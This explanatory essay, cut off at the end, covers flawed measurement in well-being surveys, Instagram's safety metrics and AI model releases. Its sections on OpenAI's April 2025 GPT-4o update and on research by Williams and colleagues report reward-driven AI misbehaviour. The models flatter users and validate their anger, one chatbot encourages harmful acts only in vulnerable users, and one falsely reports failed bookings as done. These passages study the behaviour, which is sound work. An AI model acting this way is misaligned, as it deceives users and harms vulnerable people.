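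One reply is to check whether self-reported scores predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed the same people for years in Britain, Germany and Australia. They checked whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health in one year predicted whether they would move, separate, change jobs or go to hospital by the next. In all three countries, people with lower satisfaction were more likely to do so. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted the event better than income, employment, education and family facts combined, though often only slightly better.

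Each extra point of satisfaction also went with a roughly similar fall in the chance of leaving. We would expect this if people treat the steps on the scale as about equal. It doesn't prove that they do, because nobody knows whether the true link between feeling and leaving is a straight line. If that link is curved, an uneven scale could cancel out the curve and produce the same pattern.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked British and American respondents to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to drag markers for the eleven numbers along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. The researchers scored the unevenness of the spacing from 0 (equal gaps) to 1 (a single gap taking up the whole line). The average was 0.17, and other methods mostly gave figures between 0.12 and 0.17. Most people therefore space the numbers a little unevenly,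 and very uneven spacing is rare.

Kaiser and Lepinteur reran the regressions in 73 published papers on well-being, which contained about 28,000 estimates. About 60% of the estimates could change direction if any spacing between the answer options is allowed, and about 25% could if only plausible spacings are allowed. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments held up better.

The relative sizes of effects were much less stable. Unemployment lowers life satisfaction and income raises it under most spacings, but the amount of income needed to make up for losing a job varied widely. This should worry governments that use life satisfaction in cost-benefit analysis, which depends on such ratios.

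### When people use the scale differently

In their closest tests, Kaiser and Oswald compared each person's more satisfied years with their less satisfied ones. Those tests can show that a person uses numbers consistently, but not whether one person's 7 means the same as another's. If older people simply prefer high numbers, a survey will make them look happier than they are.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured differences in how people use rating scales. They used "calibration questions", which should have the same right answer for everyone. In some, respondents rated how dark each of three grey circles was from 0 to 100. In others, they read a short description of a situation and rated, for example, how well a person can remember things. The same people rated 33 aspects of their own well-being on the same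 scale.

Suppose the average respondent rates the three circles 30, 50 and 70, and one man rates them 45, 55 and 65. He uses half as much of the scale, and his ratings equal 30 + 0.5 × the average person's rating. If he then rates his life satisfaction 70, that corresponds to 80 on the average person's scale, because 30 + 0.5 × 80 = 70. Benjamin and colleagues call the 30 the shifter and the 0.5 the stretcher. A handful of calibration questions gives too noisy an estimate of these numbers for one person, so they use the method to correct averages and other statistics for groups.

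In a sample of 3,358 American online workers, people who gave higher ratings to circles and other shapes also tended to rate their own lives higher. The correlation was only 0.12, but it is hard to see why happier people would see circles as darker, so the link probably reflects a habit of choosing high numbers. Such habits varied with age, income and education, so they could distort comparisons between subgroups.

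Adjusting for scale use barely changed the relationship between life satisfaction and people's demographic characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. Different groups used the scale similarly around 70, near the average for life satisfaction, but differently at lower scores. The largest change was in measured inequality in well-being, where the variance fell by more than half after correcting for both scale use and random errors in people's answers. Without these corrections, a survey would greatly exaggerate the gap between the happiest and unhappiest people.

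The way people use a response scale can also affect estimates of how income relates to life satisfaction. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied people who answer only with a few favourite numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this. He calculates that researchers have underestimated the effect of income on life satisfaction as a result.

The calibration method also has limits. The circles measure only habits that people bring to every question, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate that these make up about three-fifths of the differences in scale use. The written descriptions are closer to the subject, but readers may fill in missing details from their own lives, so a contented person may imagine a better situation than an unhappy person would. The sample was also younger and better educated than the country's population. Kaiser, who reviewed the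 paper for the Unjournal, a service that publishes evaluations of research, called it a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

### Contentment in deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that people who are deprived for years learn to want only what they can realistically get, so they may report being content in conditions that nobody should have to accept. His 2002 article in the British Medical Journal, *Health: Perception versus Observation*, compares two Indian states. People in Kerala lived longer than those anywhere else in India but reported the most illness, while people in Bihar lived much shorter lives and reported far less. Sen's explanation is that people with little schooling or medical care may take treatable illnesses for a normal part of life. A government that assigned doctors by reported illness would therefore favor Kerala over Bihar,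 even though people in Bihar died younger.

Poor Americans do not fit this description very well. Kahneman and Deaton found that, among people without a headache, 38% of those with a household income under $1,000 a month reported a lot of sadness and worry, twice the share of those with at least $3,000 a month. Better-off people with a headache were as likely to report these feelings as poorer people without one. Divorce, asthma and spending the day alone also went with a larger increase in distress among the poor. But the interviews took place around the time of a deep recession, so some of these people had probably lost income recently and had little time to adapt. The gap might have been even wider if nobody had adapted.

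*Economic development and emotional well-being* followed 33 European countries over time and found that people's everyday feelings tended to improve when GDP rose. This is some evidence against the idea that people adjust fully and quickly to their circumstances, because if they did, the relationship should be weak or absent. But the data don't establish that growth caused the improvement, and few people in those countries live in the kind of deprivation Sen had in mind.

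Sen's objection covers two situations that call for different replies. In one, a man who loses the use of his legs may still feel worse than before, yet go back to answering 7 because he now compares himself with other patients. Benjamin and colleagues note that such a change in how he uses the scale could look like adaptation. Asking him calibration questions before and after the loss might reveal the change, provided he also uses the scale in the new way when he answers them.

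Alternatively, he may really feel as content as before. His answer is then accurate, and a better survey would not change it. Whether his contentment means that he needs no help is a moral question. Sen thinks he may still need help, and would look at what people are able to do, such as move around, read or get enough to eat.

Kaiser and Oswald's test is least useful for the people Sen worries about most. It relies on dissatisfied people leaving, and a woman who can't afford to leave a bad marriage will stay whether she rates it 2 or 8. Kaiser and Oswald say they do not know whether their results would hold in poorer countries. Outcome measures such as nutrition, schooling and life expectancy do not depend on how people have learned to describe their lives, so they can reveal hardship that a satisfaction survey would miss.

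## Instagram's count of rule-breaking content and its survey of users

In the summer of 2021, Instagram asked users whether particular things, such as an insult or an unwanted sexual advance, had happened to them on the app in the past seven days. People can misremember such events, but these questions are easier to answer than those in life-satisfaction surveys, which ask people to turn a feeling into a number. About half reported at least one bad experience. That year, Instagram's parent company, Meta (then called Facebook), published safety figures that gave a very different impression, because they showed that rule-breaking content was rare.

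Arturo Béjar, an engineer, ran Facebook's user-safety teams from 2009 to 2015. He came back in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram because his teenage daughter and her friends kept receiving unwanted sexual advances there. In October 2021 he wrote to the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the gap between Instagram's count of rule-breaking content and the results of its user survey. Two years later he testified about it to the US Senate.

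### What content prevalence leaves out

Content prevalence is a platform's estimate of the share of content views that went to rule-breaking material. The company samples views, and reviewers check what the user saw against the rules. Counting views instead of posts makes sense because a rule-breaking post matters more when more people see it.

Béjar's *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram* compares two measures of bullying and harassment on the platform. In 2021 Meta put their prevalence at 0.08%, or 8 views in every 10,000. Over the same period, 28% of users said they had witnessed bullying or harassment in the past seven days. Béjar argues that the prevalence figure misrepresents how many people see bullying.

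The two numbers can both be accurate because one is a share of views and the other a share of people, and each person has many views in a week. Suppose someone looks at 410 posts a week, which is fewer than 60 a day, and each has a 0.08% chance of being bullying. The chance of seeing at least one bullying post that week is then 1 − 0.9992⁴¹⁰, or 28%. This is only an illustration, since real users differ in what they see and the survey defined bullying broadly, including disrespecting people and leaving them out.

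Prevalence, like a national average of the U-index, also can't show whether many people each see a little harmful content or a few people see most of it.

Instagram's rules are narrow. In his email to Zuckerberg, Béjar described how his daughter, then 16, had posted about cars and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her deeply but came nowhere near breaking the rules. The email is in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, a collection of files that Béjar gave the Senate with his own notes. It also includes Facebook research from 2018 in which users rated borderline content just as harmful as content that broke the rules.

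According to *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), well over 90% of the issues that people were reporting to Facebook by 2015 did not break its rules. Many of those reports had little to do with harm, though. The files include slides from a project with Yale University on reports by 13- and 14-year-olds in late 2012. In 71% of reports about photos, the user only wanted to remove a tag or flag spam. Users who just didn't like a photo made 71% of the requests to take one down, and users who called it harmful made 16%.

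Béjar also reported that in half of the incidents teenagers described as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to Facebook's staff. A photo of a party can hurt a classmate who wasn't invited, but a reviewer who doesn't know the people involved can't tell.

The percentage also barely reflects harm in private messages. Among users who had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week, 68.6% had received it in a direct message or chat, according to slides about the 2021 survey that later became a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). Strangers made 93.8% of the advances. A message to one teenager adds a single view to an enormous total, if the company counts it at all, so thousands of such messages would barely change the percentage. Béjar says that Meta publishes no figure for unwanted sexual advances.

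### The 2021 survey

The slides describe the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework survey, which Instagram's staff called BEEF. The researchers drew up a list of 22 issues from all the channels users have for sending the company complaints and comments. They then surveyed a random sample of users in late June and early July 2021. Béjar says hundreds of thousands of people around the world took part.

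The researchers asked each respondent about five of the 22 issues, chosen at random, which kept the survey short while still covering the whole list. Respondents could say that the problem had occurred in the past week, earlier, or never, and the researchers counted only the first answer. The second answer came from an older company survey called TRIPS (Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey). According to an internal guide to TRIPS, people might report an old incident as a recent one if they didn't have this option.

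If a respondent reported any recent problems, the survey software picked one at random and showed questions about where it had happened, how often, how the person had felt and what they had done about it. The most common reaction was to block or mute the account responsible, and the second most common was to close Instagram.

Overall, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about in the past week. The share was 54.1% at ages 13–15, 57.3% at 16–17 and 55.7% at 18–21, but only 31.2% at 45 and over. This oldest group had the lowest rate on 21 of the 22 issues. Some of that difference may reflect how much time people of different ages spend in the app.

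Girls and boys reported problems at different rates. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys said they had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. Boys were more likely to say that someone had bullied them (14.4%, compared with 8.6% of girls). These differences mostly held at other ages too. An average for all teenagers would understate how often girls felt worse about themselves and how often boys were bullied.

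The survey also worked as an experiment. During the first half of 2021, Instagram had withheld new features meant to improve safety and well-being from a holdout group of users. The researchers surveyed both this group and users who had the features. If people exaggerate or forget bad experiences, they should do so equally in both groups, so a difference between the groups is better evidence than either group's rate alone.

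Users with the new features were less likely to report disturbing violent images and trouble posting, and more likely to report worries about how Instagram used their data. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on the other issues they compared. They chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point, so the features probably had little effect on most of these issues. They could have missed a smaller benefit, such as half a percentage point, which would still affect many people on a service of Instagram's size.

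### From a bad experience to a removed post

In his email to Zuckerberg, Béjar combined the survey result with figures on reporting. He wrote that 51% of users had a bad or harmful experience in a week, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down. At those rates, about one in every 5,000 people who had a bad experience would see the content removed.

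The gap between bad experiences and removals comes almost entirely from people not reporting. If Instagram had taken down everything that users reported, removals would have risen from 102 to 5,100, only 1% of the number of people who had a bad experience. A company that judged its safety work by how well it handled reports could get a perfect score while missing the other 99% of those people.

The calculation doesn't show that the other 509,898 people needed Instagram to remove something. Someone who blocks a rude stranger may be satisfied with that, and someone annoyed by the number of ads has no post to report. Some unsuccessful reports were probably about content the company was right to leave up. The email also doesn't explain how Béjar arrived at 1% and 2%.

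Whether people report a problem depends partly on how easy and useful reporting seems. Béjar testified that when Facebook first offered 13- and 14-year-olds a set of questions about bullying and harassment, 11% completed it. After the company rewrote the questions in teenagers' own language and offered help suited to the problem, 82% did. The Yale slides show a much smaller gain in a randomised comparison, from 77% with the original version to 80% with the new one, so the two sets of figures probably measure different things. Both sets cover only people who had already started a report, so they don't show how to persuade the 99% who never start one.

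### How far the survey can be trusted

The 51.6% figure depends heavily on how many questions each person got. Suppose each issue affects 13.5% of users in a week, independently of the others. Researchers would find that 13.5% of people had a bad experience if they asked each person about one issue, 51.6% if they asked about five, and 96% if they asked about all 22. In reality some people have several problems at once, so the figure for all 22 issues would be lower than 96%, but it could not be below 51.6%.

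The total also mixes serious harm with minor annoyance. The 22 issues include seeing too many ads, the app crashing, losing a password and feeling that not enough people see one's posts. When the researchers multiplied how common each issue was by how often it happened to those affected, seeing too many ads ranked first and witnessing bullying second. The total gives an app crash the same weight as a sexual advance to a 14-year-old, so it measures harm poorly, and the results for single issues are much more useful.

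Another issue was the belief that Instagram had wrongly removed a post. Stricter moderation could reduce the prevalence of rule-breaking content but lead more users to report this bad experience.

The results by age have a further weakness, because only 67.5% of respondents gave their age. People who reported a recent problem had to answer follow-up questions before the age question, so they had more chances to give up before reaching it than people who were asked their age straight away. If more of them did, the rates for each age group would be too low, unless the researchers corrected for this.

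The best-known figure from the survey was wrong at first. Béjar told Zuckerberg that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, but Instagram's researchers later revised this to 13%. According to Béjar's notes, the original figure was a share of the teenagers who had reported some bad experience instead of all teenagers in the age group. This is consistent with the survey's other results, since 54.1% of the age group had at least one bad experience, and 54.1% of 24.4% is 13.2%.

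Béjar's email gave two other figures for the same age group, and the same correction applies to both. The table compares the corrected figures with the rates for girls and boys in the court exhibit.

| Ages 13–15, past seven days | In Béjar's email | After the correction | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13.2% | – | – |
| Felt worse because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21.3% | 27.4% | 14.6% |
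| Target of bullying | 21.8% | 11.8% | 8.6% | 14.4% |

In the last two rows, the corrected figure falls about midway between the rates for girls and boys, as it should if the age group has similar numbers of each. The uncorrected figures are higher than both rates, which could only happen if the many users whose sex Instagram did not know had far worse experiences. In his written testimony, Béjar mentions the revision only for unwanted advances, although he warns in his notes that all three original figures are unadjusted.

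Béjar's notes also say that only people with a bad experience gave their age, but the slides contradict this. The researchers found that 54.1% of the age group had a bad experience, and that figure would have been 100% if only those people had given their age. More likely, the survey asked everyone their age, and the first table left out those who had no bad experience to report.

The correction nearly halved the figure for unwanted advances. Even so, about one in eight of the youngest users received one in a single week, which the measure of content prevalence did not show.

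### Meta's reply and the New Mexico case

Meta responded to Béjar that it uses both measures. His own documents partly support this. The guide to TRIPS describes a continuing survey across Facebook and Instagram, which product teams could use to check whether people noticed less harm after a change. The holdout comparison in the BEEF survey served the same purpose.

Béjar also objected to the company publishing content prevalence while keeping the survey results to itself, which meant parents and governments saw only the more reassuring number. He wants the law to require social media companies to survey teenagers and publish the results every quarter, broken down by age, sex and location. He proposes penalties if fewer than 90% of teenagers say they know what to do when something bad happens and that doing so helps. Penalties would give companies a reason to soften their survey questions,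 so an outside body would probably have to write them.

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023, and the BEEF slides entered the court record the next month. In March 2026 a jury agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. Meta's lawyers had argued that the company discloses the risks and tries to remove harmful material, while admitting that some gets through. A spokesperson told CBS News that Meta would appeal.

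The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, decided the rest of the case in August. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he found that Meta had contributed substantially to a youth mental health crisis in the state and ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. He also found that Meta's prevalence reports do not adequately inform the public about the risks to young users, partly because the reports are hard to find. Meta's home page has no direct link to the site that holds them, and new users see no link when they sign up.

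The judge also relied on Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, who testified that the reports measure how well Meta detects problems, not how common the problems are. This criticism fits counts of removed posts better than prevalence, because a random sample of views can include harmful posts that the company's filters missed. But reviewers still judge the sample by Meta's own rules, so Lubin is right that teenagers can't learn from the reports what users experience.

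The judgment does not name the BEEF survey, so it is not a ruling on the survey's quality. It does cite other internal research, including a 2022 presentation in which 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use.

Some of the judge's orders address the gaps that Béjar described. Meta must give users a visible and simple way to report unwanted sexual advances, and must respond promptly to those who use it. Béjar had told the Senate that minors had no such way to report them. But the judge did not order Meta to publish surveys of its users. Young users in New Mexico will instead see a weekly banner linking to safety information, including the site with the prevalence reports that Béjar had found inadequate.

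Meta must also improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% over five years. A higher rate would mean that the company was finding a larger share of the material, but not necessarily that fewer children were being harmed, because the total amount of abuse could grow at the same time.

The judge refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, partly because he thought this would probably violate free-speech protections. He also refused to appoint a child safety monitor. He compared Meta to a polluting factory, where a monitor would normally check whether known pollutants were within satisfactory levels. The state's monitor, he wrote, would have had to decide what to test for and what level was acceptable. A regular survey of users could supply the measurements, but someone would still have to set the limit for problems such as unwanted sexual advances.

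ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the orders apply only to New Mexico and that Meta has no deadline for introducing the new safeguards. Meta has said it will appeal this ruling too, and the five-year compliance period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond. Thirty-four other states are suing Meta in federal court, where a judge has narrowed their claims but allowed them to proceed, according to the order published by FindLaw.

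## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

Instagram's prevalence figure did not include users' opinions, but OpenAI consulted users about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Their approval helped persuade the company to release it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

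The update flattered people, and OpenAI wrote that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. Even a rare effect could therefore have reached many of them within days.

### Thumbs ratings as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to prompts, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

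An invented example shows how that could happen. A user describes a weak business plan, and the model could give a candid reply or a flattering one. The main signal gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

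Testing changes one at a time can miss this. Suppose two changes each shift 20% of the weight towards whatever users like. The candid reply still scores higher after either change alone, but scores lower after both. OpenAI similarly explained that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The other changes included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations.

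In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) suspects that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was too easy to exploit, because training with several rewards tends to increase whichever is easiest to increase. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Reviewers paid to rate answers to other people's prompts don't have their own pride at stake.

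### The four checks

OpenAI used four kinds of check before releasing an update.

| Check | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed test sets | Weaker maths, coding or chat performance | Any behaviour without a test, including sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Help for malicious users, bad answers about suicide or health | Harm from agreeing with an ordinary user |
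| Hands-on trials by staff experts | Odd behaviour that nobody had thought to test | How common or harmful the behaviour was |
| Small A/B test | Answers that users disliked, falling use | Harm that users enjoyed, noticed later or rarely suffered |

OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of their tests were yet part of the release process. Its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

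The two reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. This was weak evidence that HH was better for them. A new reward signal had trained HH to get users' approval, and the A/B test measured approval again, so it was not an independent check on that signal.

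Lambert writes that the people who train model behaviour at leading labs told him they were not trying to increase user retention. Even if that is true, a company that chooses between versions partly by how often users return can end up with a model that keeps them coming back.

OpenAI says that some of the staff who tested HH by hand thought the model "felt" slightly off and were more concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Three employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem among themselves but left it out of their formal feedback. If managers did hear the specific complaint, they could have delayed the launch and tested for sycophancy, whereas a remark that the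 model felt off gave them much less to act on.

OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. Its account gives no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how large the apparent improvement was. The complaints after the launch also don't prove that the test was wrong about the average user, since people who complain in public are not a random sample of users.

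### Early approval and later costs

Like the buyers in the simulated online shop, ChatGPT's users usually rate an answer before they know the results of following it. If ChatGPT tells a man he was right to cut off his sister, he may give the answer a thumbs-up that evening, long before he learns how the quarrel has hurt him. The answer also affects his sister, but she doesn't get to rate it. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

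In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such advice on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of their three experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either approved of the poster's actions or agreed with the forum.

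In the third experiment of their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. They instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

The table shows the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on a 1-to-7 scale. Willingness to repair the relationship combines answers to three questions, about apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour.

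| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

An A/B test on quality ratings and intention to return would have favoured the sycophantic chatbot in all three experiments. Participants also trusted it more. The results did not depend on treating the steps of the rating scale as equal, an assumption Bond and Lang criticised in happiness research.

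When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference. In the second experiment, participants who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from AI, but it influenced both groups about equally.

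The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured intentions after a single exchange, not whether anyone later lost a friend or regretted the advice. The results are strong evidence that people initially approve of flattering replies, but only indirect evidence of later harm. Researchers have since examined thumbs ratings in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, where users had not been assigned a flattering or critical version.

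Sycophancy was also common in models that nobody had withdrawn. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The GPT-4o version they tested dated from November 2024, five months before the April update. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving the problem would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

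### Harm to the few who reward it

Sycophancy can also be worse for some users than for others. Five months before the update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapy chatbot, and users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When all the users approved of encouragement, the model soon learned to encourage them.

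The researchers then made only 2% of users respond this way, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and advise everyone else properly. It could tell the two groups apart from background information, such as a user's heavy dependence on the chatbot. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, but treating the groups differently kept it and also gained the approval of the 2%.

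This chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped making that false claim and began to talk users out of booking instead.

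Language models played all the users, and the researchers had written the vulnerable ones to reward bad answers. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not that it did so in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's memory could, however, supply similar cues about real users. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Testing for this is difficult because, as Lambert points out, OpenAI would have to invent test users who represent the huge range of real ones.

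An A/B test would probably miss such a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. A test with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them. If all 70 switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### What OpenAI changed

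The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not want to lose the gains it had brought in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in general use for only about four days, so most of these people were probably using other versions. The cases also can't show how many of the crises would have happened without a chatbot.

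In its May post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish the known limitations of each update. In its first statement, it had promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose between personalities.

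The company kept at least some of these promises. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, describes a sycophancy score that the company used as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests with real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The similar drops suggest that the improvement was not limited to the test conversations. Both sets of results depend on how OpenAI defines sycophancy, and training a model against a score can reinforce forms of flattery that the score misses.

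Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and felt they had lost a friend. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer approving replies. By late 2025, users could choose a friendlier personality. In October, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had added a measure of sycophancy but kept a target for daily users that could reward sycophantic replies.

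OpenAI now also tests for emotional reliance, at least among younger users. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult conversations of this kind with users under 18. These tests check whether a reply follows the company's rules for teenagers, so they do not measure whether the teenagers become less dependent.

### Upgrades that improve the average

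A higher total score can hide losses, even in the abilities that offline evaluations cover. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 benchmark items and ran each item 50 times per model. Repetition matters because a model may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. They counted an item as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

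| Upgrade and benchmark | Change in average, points | Items that improved | Items that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5, graduate-level knowledge (500 items) | +2.3 | 41 | 25 |
| 5.4 to 5.5, olympiad maths (100) | +7.3 | 17 | 6 |
| 5.4 to 5.5, following instructions (300) | +1.9 | 34 | 25 |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, graduate-level knowledge (500) | +1.4 | 38 | 22 |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, olympiad maths (100) | −4.1 | 9 | 15 |
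| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions (300) | −3.9 | 20 | 40 |

The upgrade to GPT-5.5 raised all three averages but made 56 items reliably worse. To check that these declines were not due to chance, Xu and Wu shuffled the labels showing which model had given each answer and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no item passed their test for a change.

A single run of each model would have missed most of the losses. Xu and Wu found 202 reliable losses across these two upgrades and the direct step from 5.4 to Sol. When they picked one answer per model at random, only 87 of those cases went from a correct answer to a wrong one.

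Whether a loss matters depends on the user. Sol's 3.9-point drop in following instructions almost disappeared when Xu and Wu used a scoring rule that tolerates small formatting differences. A person reading the answer might not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

These figures probably overstate how much a typical workload would change, because the researchers chose benchmarks with many items that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The figures are also counts of benchmark items, not users, so 25 worse items do not mean that 5% of users are worse off. But a company that mostly asks the kinds of question the model got worse at would be worse off after an upgrade that looked good on average.

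OpenAI had a related problem with usage limits. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Xu and Wu, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that before launching Sol, his team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases of much heavier use.

### How much weight to give testers' doubts

The hand-testers' doubts about the April update proved justified, which is why people remember the episode. But one case doesn't show how reliable testers are. To know that, OpenAI would also have to count the times they disliked a good update or approved a bad one. The March version was sycophantic too, and the published accounts don't report whether the testers objected to it.

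Lambert thinks OpenAI made the wrong call, but he still considers it risky to rely on impressions, because new models often behave oddly and testers can convince themselves that a model is good or bad. Measurement can also be more accurate than human judgment. When OpenAI had people check an automated grader's findings on factual errors, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. A closer look at the disagreements suggested that the grader tended to catch more of the real errors, although OpenAI did this review itself.

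A rule that any serious doubt blocks a release could block many good updates. If 5 of every 100 updates had a serious fault, and testers objected to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones, the rule would stop 4 faulty updates and 19 good ones. Some of those 19 might fix errors in medical answers or make the model less sycophantic, so delaying them would harm users too. Lambert asks whether HH might have been a far better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate.

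OpenAI could instead treat an objection as a reason to run a targeted test. If that test caught 90% of the faulty updates and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones, the company would stop, on average, between 3 and 4 faulty updates and about 2 good ones. In April 2025, OpenAI could have responded to the testers' unease about HH's tone by spending a few days on a sycophancy test. This approach works only if somebody can turn the unease into something measurable, so a company would still need a rule for doubts that nobody can explain. If testers wrote down what they expected to go wrong and the company checked their predictions after each launch, it would at least learn how often such doubts prove right.

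## Leaderboards and preference votes when groups of users disagree

OpenAI considered pairwise preferences when it decided to launch the April update, and preference models and Arena's ranking also use them as data. Each of these uses requires combining the votes of people who want different things into a single score for each model or answer.

### From votes to a ranking

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each model a score, s, and predicts how often model A will win a vote against model B:

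P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

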